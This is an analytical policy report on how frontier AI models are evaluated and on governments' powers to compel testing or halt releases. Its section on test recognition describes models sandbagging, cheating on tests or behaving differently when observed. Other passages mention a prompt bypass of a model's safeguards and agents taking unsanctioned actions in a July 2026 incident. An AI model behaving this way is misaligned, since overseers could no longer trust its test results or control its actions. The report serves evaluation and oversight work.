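An automatic score does not distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that never got a fair attempt. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found problems such as refusals and faults in tool use. A user who rewords the request or repairs the tool may succeed where the test recorded a failure. Earlier joint tests had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the institute.

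The token limit can greatly affect a model's test results. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. According to AISI, the longest task in the set in May would have taken a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, but even half that increase would change an official's view of a model.

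A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, including serious cyberattacks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A score that is still rising at the limit is only a minimum, but if it has levelled off, testers have better grounds for thinking they have seen most of what the model can do with those tools.

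Short access makes these problems worse. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a laboratory with one week could complete only three such runs in sequence. It can run many copies at once, but testers still have to read the transcripts, find out what went wrong, improve the setup and try again. These rounds cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

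### How much ten attempts can show

Chance also causes error in test results. If a model has a fixed success rate on a task and each attempt is independent, three successes in ten attempts give a best estimate of 30 percent, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40 if the true rate were 7 percent, as would three or fewer if it were 65 percent.

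The two Mythos Preview versions succeeded in three and six of ten attempts at The Last Ones. The exact interval for six successes in ten is 26 to 88 percent, and any rate between 26 and 65 percent fits both scores. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, a paper on the statistics of model testing, treats a gap between two models as meaningful when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious, because intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

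When a model fails every time, the useful question is how high its success rate could still be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures, this upper bound is about 26 percent. The table shows how more attempts narrow the ranges.

| Result | True success rates that fit it |
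|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 40 percent |
| 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 percent |
| 60 of 100 | 50 to 70 percent |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26 percent |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5 percent |
| 0 of 299 | Up to 1 percent |

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail ten tests in a row about 60 percent of the time. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92 percent of the time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 299 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000. A national laboratory could pay that for one simulation and one model, but it would struggle to do so for every combination of model, task and token limit.

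Laboratories can use fewer attempts for easier measurements. In *Optimal stopping*, AISI introduced software that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success. In trials on public benchmarks, the software cut the number of planned attempts by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the score estimates. The reduction would be smaller for a simulation with only ten planned attempts.

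All these intervals allow only for chance. A thousand attempts with a faulty tool would give a precise but wrong answer.

### Tests that the best models have outgrown

A perfect score also leaves the model's ability uncertain. GPT-6 Astra finished Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, which fits any true success rate above about 76 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 fits any rate above about 78 percent. The newer model was faster and cheaper in the simulation, but the success rates can't show which model would do better against a harder target. METR (2026), a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, observes that many human-relevant benchmarks stop being useful as models become very good.

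The British institute's short cyber tasks reached this point in spring 2026. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. AISI could estimate a rough minimum for the model's time horizon, but the upper end was very uncertain.

Models improve while a replacement test is being built. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading models can handle tasks twice as long by the time such a test is ready. Designers therefore have to make a test much harder than the models available during development can manage. A test that has become too easy for the leading models is still useful for weaker ones, including open-weight models that are several months behind.

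While a model fails a hard test, its developer can cite the failures as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the model passes, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that success on the test does not lead to harm in the real world.

### From ability to harm

Leading models outperformed experts on biology question sets before anyone had run a large trial of whether the models help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. For eight weeks,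 the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

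The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

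The participants' experience suggests why high benchmark scores did not lead to more success. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

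Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do the tasks separately, so the trial does not show whether a beginner could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a model's mistakes. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and by December 2026 companies had released several generations of stronger models. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a high score on biology questions means a beginner could do the work, but it is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are harmless.

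A similar dispute followed the release of models with strong hacking abilities. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could not cause one, because attackers may need time to learn how to use it and safeguards may have stopped some of them.

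### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several measurements from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

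Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured nine leading models this way and found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

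Li and her co-authors, two of whom work at the British institute, repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The 2025 and 2026 studies used different transcripts, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness of being tested, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked. The real conversations in the study came from public collections that may not resemble what any one company's users send. The style of the model that wrote a conversation also affected whether other models classified it as real, and the researchers could only partly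 correct for this.

None of this measures whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluation awareness still casts more doubt on failures and good behaviour than on verified successes. A model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks, except by cheating, so a verified success remains good evidence of ability. Failures and good behaviour are much easier to fake, and most claims of safety depend on such results.

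### Safeguards and changes after testing

Attacking a model's safeguards can prove that they can fail, but not that they will hold, even if a series of attacks is unsuccessful. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted in a briefing that NIST and others had found that no AI system can be fully secured. In a later report, released in November 2026, GAO found that Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT had each supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk.

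A safeguard test result goes out of date as soon as the developer changes a filter or an attacker finds a new way past it. Measurements of ability also go out of date, even if officials have confirmed that the released model's weights are still the ones the laboratory tested. Users build better tools for the model, and the price of running it falls. An attack that needed too many tokens to be worth attempting at release may be affordable a year later. A report on a model should state its date and the token limit used in the tests, and officials should not rely on it for years.

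### Ways to get better evidence

One remedy is to examine the model's internal activity rather than rely on its answers. Li and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which researchers detected evaluation awareness in the activity of open-weight models. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, found that strengthening or suppressing the relevant activity changed models' safety-related behaviour. A laboratory with the model's weights could run a test normally, then repeat it with this activity suppressed. If the model behaved worse the second time, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing the activity could also have disturbed something else.

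These studies support examining a model's internals as a research method, but outside testers can rarely do this with a closed frontier model. Developers can more easily share the model's chain of thought, but it is weaker evidence. Apollo Research found that models without a separate reasoning stage mentioned being in a test less than 1 percent of the time, yet did not obviously behave as if unaware of it.

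Good evidence supports testing models again after release. The institute's estimates changed when it tested a later version of Mythos Preview and when it raised the token limits. It now tests leading models at several limits and is trying to work out how many tokens a test needs to give an informative result. Laboratories should also repeat old tests on each new model, because it may not have kept every ability of the old one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set.

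In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed testing a new model by having it rewrite the last reply in real conversations. Li and colleagues tried versions that replaced up to nine messages, but the style of the original model still affected whether other models judged the conversations to be real. Such tests may still be more natural than invented ones, but their designers cannot assume that a model will mistake them for ordinary use.

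Developers can also write a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The institute published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities, and an example in 2025 for arguing that safeguards prevent misuse. To make the first argument, a developer would need to show that its tests covered the relevant attacks and that the model failed them even when testers drew out its best performance. The developer of GPT-6 Astra could hardly show this after the model finished Zero Energy in every completed run, so its safety case would have to depend on safeguards.

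There is little direct evidence that writing a safety case makes a model safer. The main advantage of a safety case is that readers can see which assumptions its conclusion depends on and challenge the doubtful ones. Li and colleagues recommend reporting evaluation awareness alongside other test results, so that no one writing a safety case can simply assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

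Monitoring gives evidence about real use, which no test can fully imitate, but it can detect a problem late. In the British institute's July 2026 incident, staff stopped the runs three days after the agents began taking unsanctioned actions. The institute has also been testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and it reported in July that problems remained unresolved.

A developer can monitor a closed model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people run. So governments have to rely much more on tests before release for open-weight models, and those tests should also measure what the model can do after someone has trained it further.

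## Which bodies can compel access or stop a release?

A laboratory can test a closed model before release only if the developer provides it. The European Commission can demand access to a model that a company sells in Europe, and Chinese providers have to give inspectors technical help. UK AISI and the American centre, which do most of the testing, still have to ask developers for access.

A government may have the power to demand information about a model, demand the model itself, delay or forbid its release, or fine its developer, and it can have one of these powers without the others. In June 2026 the US government had two of Anthropic's models shut down on the day it sent the order, although no general law would have let it demand either model for testing.

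### The American agreements

The American centre first got access to unreleased models through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. These were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A company could therefore stop sending its models without breaking the law.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar voluntary agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The new agreements cover more of these companies. None of the agreements lets the centre delay a release or fine anyone.

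### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge of reviewing frontier models. They must consult the Commerce Department and NIST, the American centre's parent body.

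The order gave the departments 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

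The order sets the review period at up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. If a company wanted to share a model with partners on 1 March and sell it from 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only two days would still be within the terms of the order.

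The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The American centre's own agreements do allow it to test for biological and chemical risks.

The White House weakened the plan before the president signed it. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

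Section 3(c) of the final order states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This gives developers limited protection because officials keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

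### An unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework in August. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). More than a month later, it was still not public (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

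Even the invited companies have to rely largely on memory for what the final framework contains, because officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it at the August meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials had earlier sent the companies a draft and received their changes. People familiar with the framework told Axios that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One said the definition amounted to officials telling companies, "you know what I mean".

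The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

A writer in Semafor partly defended the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the framework's real use is to give the government advance notice of what is coming. On this view, officials would reasonably want to keep secret what they learned about new methods of attack and defence.

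The government could keep its tests secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules did this for decades. They stated the encryption strength or computer performance they covered, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A published threshold would reveal little to an attacker, and a developer could work out before training ends whether to expect a review. Without one, companies outside the meetings are at a disadvantage, and critics cited by Nolan (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

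Another criticism is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres do not rely on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

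### The order that halted Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

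The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 under a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight other models the company tried could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government gave no details of its concern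 in its letter, so no one could weigh that concern against Anthropic's findings.

Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

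In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. Still, the timing suggests that a government able to stop a model can get better access to later ones.

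Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law. They give officials no right to examine a model and set no standard that a developer can meet to resume selling it. They also restrict foreigners' access, and halted Fable completely only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

### How voluntary is the American review?

Later that June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed. According to De Mooy, the restriction lasted two weeks and roughly 100 organisations were approved, with no published criteria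 for choosing them.

The government then became involved in choosing who gets early access to other models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need official approval for which partners receive their most powerful models. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official's reply that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts can be true if a company makes the final decision knowing what happened to Anthropic.

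TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that have or want federal contracts. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware, so developers knew that a dispute with the administration could affect their other business.

The review is legally voluntary, but a large American developer with foreign customers and federal contracts is much less free to refuse in practice, because the government has other ways to hurt it. A foreign company that publishes its weights faces no such pressure. Informal pressure therefore works best on companies that already cooperate with the testers, and those companies have no rules to rely on if officials go too far.

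### Britain's dependence on consent

Parliament has not given UK AISI any legal power over developers, so the institute cannot demand documents or a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Its access comes from voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that no major AI developer is based in Britain. The institute mainly attracts companies with skilled testing that finds weaknesses before attackers do. For example, Anthropic had the institute and other groups attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch.

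A developer's willingness to give testers access may not be enough if its own government objects. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (Reuters, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official separately confirmed the report to Bloomberg (in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The evidence for the request is good, although it comes mostly from unnamed officials.

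The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

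UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier that month. This is consistent with the American request, which concerned the order of testing and did not ask the companies to exclude the British permanently. American testers may have finished with Astra before the British received it. If not, the official was wrong to say the policy applied to every new model. The reports do not give the dates needed to tell.

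De Zoete's letter also acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. This may have been due to more than the order of testing, because Anthropic had been coordinating with the US government since June over which foreign partners could use Mythos models.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, presents this as a reversal of the American policy. Narayan spoke of retaining access, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But he warned that anyone relying on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed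 about the permanence of any outcome". The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

A British law could require testing as a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would protect the institute from a developer that lost interest. It would help much less against the White House, because a company that faced a British demand for its model and an American order to withhold it would probably obey the American order and keep the model off the British market.

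### The European Commission's powers

Outside China, the European Commission has the broadest formal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out these powers, and Article 101 covers fines. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

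Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a company for not answering or for giving an incorrect or misleading answer.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The AI Office must consult the board that represents the member states before an evaluation, so it could not easily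 arrange one in the last week before a launch.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model and can do so while officials are still asking questions.

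The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a violation. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

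The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so the AI Office could not use these powers to examine a model like Mythos 5.1 while its developer offers it only to American organisations. British testers have no legal powers, but they have seen some models before release, when the Commission could not yet have demanded access.

### Audits in Illinois and powers in Asia

Illinois's law, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further than those of New York and California by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor can compare a company's safety plan with its records to check whether staff ran the planned tests. An audit does not replace a government laboratory, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without learning anything new about what the model can do.

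China's regulators can inspect and suspend public AI services, and they have more control over market access than any Western government. But their published rules exempt models that a company uses only internally.

South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and inspect a company it suspects of breaking the AI Basic Act, and order the company to stop the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. Japan's 2025 law lets the government investigate and give advice but contains no fines. A large developer might still follow the advice for the sake of its reputation, but the government could not make it hand over a model.

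### The case for compulsory testing

Voluntary testing works only while developers agree to it. The Congressional Research Service warns that under the American scheme, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Companies that are in a hurry or expect bad results have the most reason to decline. Compulsory testing would also keep careful companies from losing time to competitors that skip the tests.

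Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers cannot fill the gap because they lack capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument is strongest for tests involving weapons, where the questions may be secret, and weaker for tests of safeguards, which private testers already run for developers.

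A testing law could also protect developers from the government. After the June order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default if the period expires. Developers now have none of these protections, although they face much of the pressure that a compulsory system would bring.

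### The case against

The main technical objection to compulsory review is that the tests are not good enough to decide whether a model should be released. A laboratory can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a review might delay useful models while giving false reassurance about others. This is a good argument against requiring every model to pass a test before release, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to provide their models for testing, because officials can learn from a result without making release depend on it.

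Officials could also abuse the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told The Register that government involvement in early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. He was criticising the voluntary order. A law with published criteria and an independent judge would reduce this danger, but a law that left the decision to one political appointee could increase it.

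If the United States delayed the release of its models by 60 days, their lead of four to seven months over the best Chinese open-weight models would shrink by about 30 to 50 percent, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. American companies could use the time to work on their next models, so the loss would be mostly commercial. But security teams would also wait longer for tools that could help them find and fix weaknesses.

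Finally, the government may not have enough testers. The American centre has a small budget, and developers change their models often. If every substantial change needed a review, officials would have to choose between long queues and superficial tests. Compulsion might also make companies less helpful. A developer that volunteers a model can assign engineers to help the testers use it well, but under orders it may provide only what the law requires.

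The strongest position is to make access compulsory for the few largest developers and to set a much higher standard for blocking a release. Giving access is a relatively small burden on a developer, and a government needs it to judge whether a release should be blocked. Wrongly blocking a release does far more harm, so officials should have to convince someone outside their own department that the block is justified.

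### Bills before Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto bills. With all members voting, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republican senators. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

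The American AI Security Act comes closest to compulsory testing. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, plus another 30 if necessary, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

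MeriTalk notes that the developer could also release the model if the government missed its deadline. This would prevent officials from blocking a release by doing nothing. But if Congress did not pay for enough testers, models would reach the market after a 60-day wait without a proper examination.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover development and internal use, so it could apply months before a planned release. The bill would also require independent audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties in these areas, which could conflict with audit laws like Illinois's. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only weaker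 state laws. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After certain incidents, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and developers that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the attack.

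Anthropic's draft bill sets the strictest standard for stopping a model, requiring a near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. On Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass, the June order would not have met the bill's standard, so the company would benefit from its own proposal. Requiring a judge's approval is still a sensible protection, as long as the judge can act within hours in an emergency.

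The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks.

### Powers by jurisdiction

The table shows the powers that governments have in December 2026, and leaves out those in pending bills.

| Jurisdiction | Demand information | Demand the model | Delay or forbid release | Fine |
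|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No general duty on developers; they share information by agreement | By agreement only | Export controls, as in June 2026 | For breaking export controls, but not for declining a review |
| New York, California and Illinois | Incident and risk reports; independent audits in Illinois from 2027 | Not in New York or California | New York forbids large developers to operate without a current registration statement from 2027 | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and $1 million in California |
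| United Kingdom | By agreement only | By agreement only | No power for UK AISI | No power for UK AISI |
| European Union | Yes, under Article 91 | Yes, under Article 92, for models on the EU market | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Yes, for public services | Providers must give inspectors technical help | Officials can suspend services and have foreign ones blocked | Up to 100,000 yuan for failing to file an algorithm |
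| South Korea | Yes, if the ministry suspects a violation | No specific testing power | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | The government can investigate and ask for cooperation | No | No | No |

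## How independent are the laboratories?

A laboratory can be independent of ministers, of the companies whose models it tests, and in what it publishes. These questions help to judge each kind of independence:

- **Ministers:** who appoints the director, and who can dismiss her?
- **Companies:** who can end the laboratory's access to a model?
- **Publication:** who has to approve a report, and who can stop it?

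The American centre, CAISSI, does badly on all three. In 2026 the White House forced out one director and halted the centre's reports, and developers can stop sending it models at any time. It has no founding statute to protect its independence, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and within days the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Some officials blamed the request on the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

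Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He resigned in July. The administration did not say why (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*), so his departure is much weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director. The Commerce Department did not say when it would appoint a permanent director (Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*), and the centre still had none in November.

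While Fall was director, the centre lost control over what it published. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal's sources were unnamed, but members of Congress noticed that the reports had stopped, and in August they began asking why.

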